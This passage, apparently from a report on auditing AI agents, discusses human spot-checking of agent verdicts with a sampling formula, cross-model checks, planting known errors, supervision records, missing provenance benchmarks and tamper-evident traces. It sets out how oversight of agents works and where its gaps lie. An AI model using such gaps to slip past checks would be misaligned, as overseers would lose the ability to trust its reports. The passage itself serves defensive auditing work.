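- regular checks by people, who compare a sample of findings with the original records.

Most of these help a reader to establish which agent produced a finding and from what. Only the human checks directly test whether the finding is right. If an agent gets a share p of its verdicts wrong, a person who rechecks n of them at random will find at least one error with probability

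1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A person has to check 59 records to have a 95% chance of finding an error if the error rate is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%. The sample has to include records in which the agent found nothing, or the person won't see what the agent missed. Wijk and colleagues had already found some cases in other ways that one of their scans missed, so the scan's count was too low.

It also makes sense to use a model from a different developer than the one under audit, or to run two models and have a person examine where they disagree, although different models often make the same mistakes. Planting a few known errors in the records would let the auditor measure directly how many the agent misses.

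The people who supervise the agent need a lasting record too. Wijk and colleagues could no longer identify the agent behind one passage they quoted, and they had forgotten some of the scans they ran on their first visit. In a dispute, an opponent could reasonably ask what those scans found.

Brömme leaves open whether collecting evidence about the audit solves the problem or only moves it up a level. Another auditing agent would also need checking. In practice, the chain of checks has to end with people whom the parties accept as independent and who have the time and access to examine the original records.

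### Missing benchmarks and missing seals

A company buying a provenance system can't look up its score on a standard test. Wang and colleagues' survey of 71 works lists 25 benchmark entries, and none covers the whole chain from the original evidence, through tools and memory, to the final action and its repair. The benchmarks for answering questions from retrieved documents include labels for evidence but no tool calls or memory. Those for long-term memory test whether an agent can recall information, but not whether anyone can trace where it came from. None of the benchmarks tests how well an agent uses provenance to repair a mistake.

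A suitable test for the battery team would include R, the article, the notes, the messages and the approval, with an answer key for the links between them. It would then introduce the laboratory's correction and score what the system withdrew.

Wang and colleagues found no agreed measure of how complete a trace is in the works they surveyed. They suggest running agents in a reference system that records everything, then comparing its trace with that of the product under test. It is easier to check whether the times in a record are consistent, because this doesn't require a known correct trace for comparison. For example, an auditor can count how often an agent used an item after someone had marked it as invalid.

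The accuracy of the links is harder to measure because careful people can draw different graphs from the same run. One annotator might say that D's claim depended on B's message, and another that the message was unnecessary because A's had already reported the result. Wang and colleagues describe three possible solutions:

- accept any graph from an agreed set
- score each link separately and give more weight to those that more annotators drew
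- compare the result with the smallest graph that explains the outputs when someone replays the run.

They recommend publishing how closely the annotators agreed with each other alongside any of these scores, because a system can't meaningfully do better than the people who wrote the reference answers.

The other main gap the survey found is that published descriptions of observability and provenance systems don't mention tamper-evident traces, although some of the systems may have protection that the descriptions leave out. The survey isn't exhaustive, since it began with 15 works and followed citations from there, and nobody outside the team checked its classifications. Seventeen of the 71 works had not been peer reviewed, and these were concentrated in areas such as monitoring, where the survey found the largest gaps.

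The Flight Recorder is one tamper-evident recorder for agents, but its developers did not test whether the evidence in a log supported the agents' claims. A buyer would still need an audit like the insurer's to find out.
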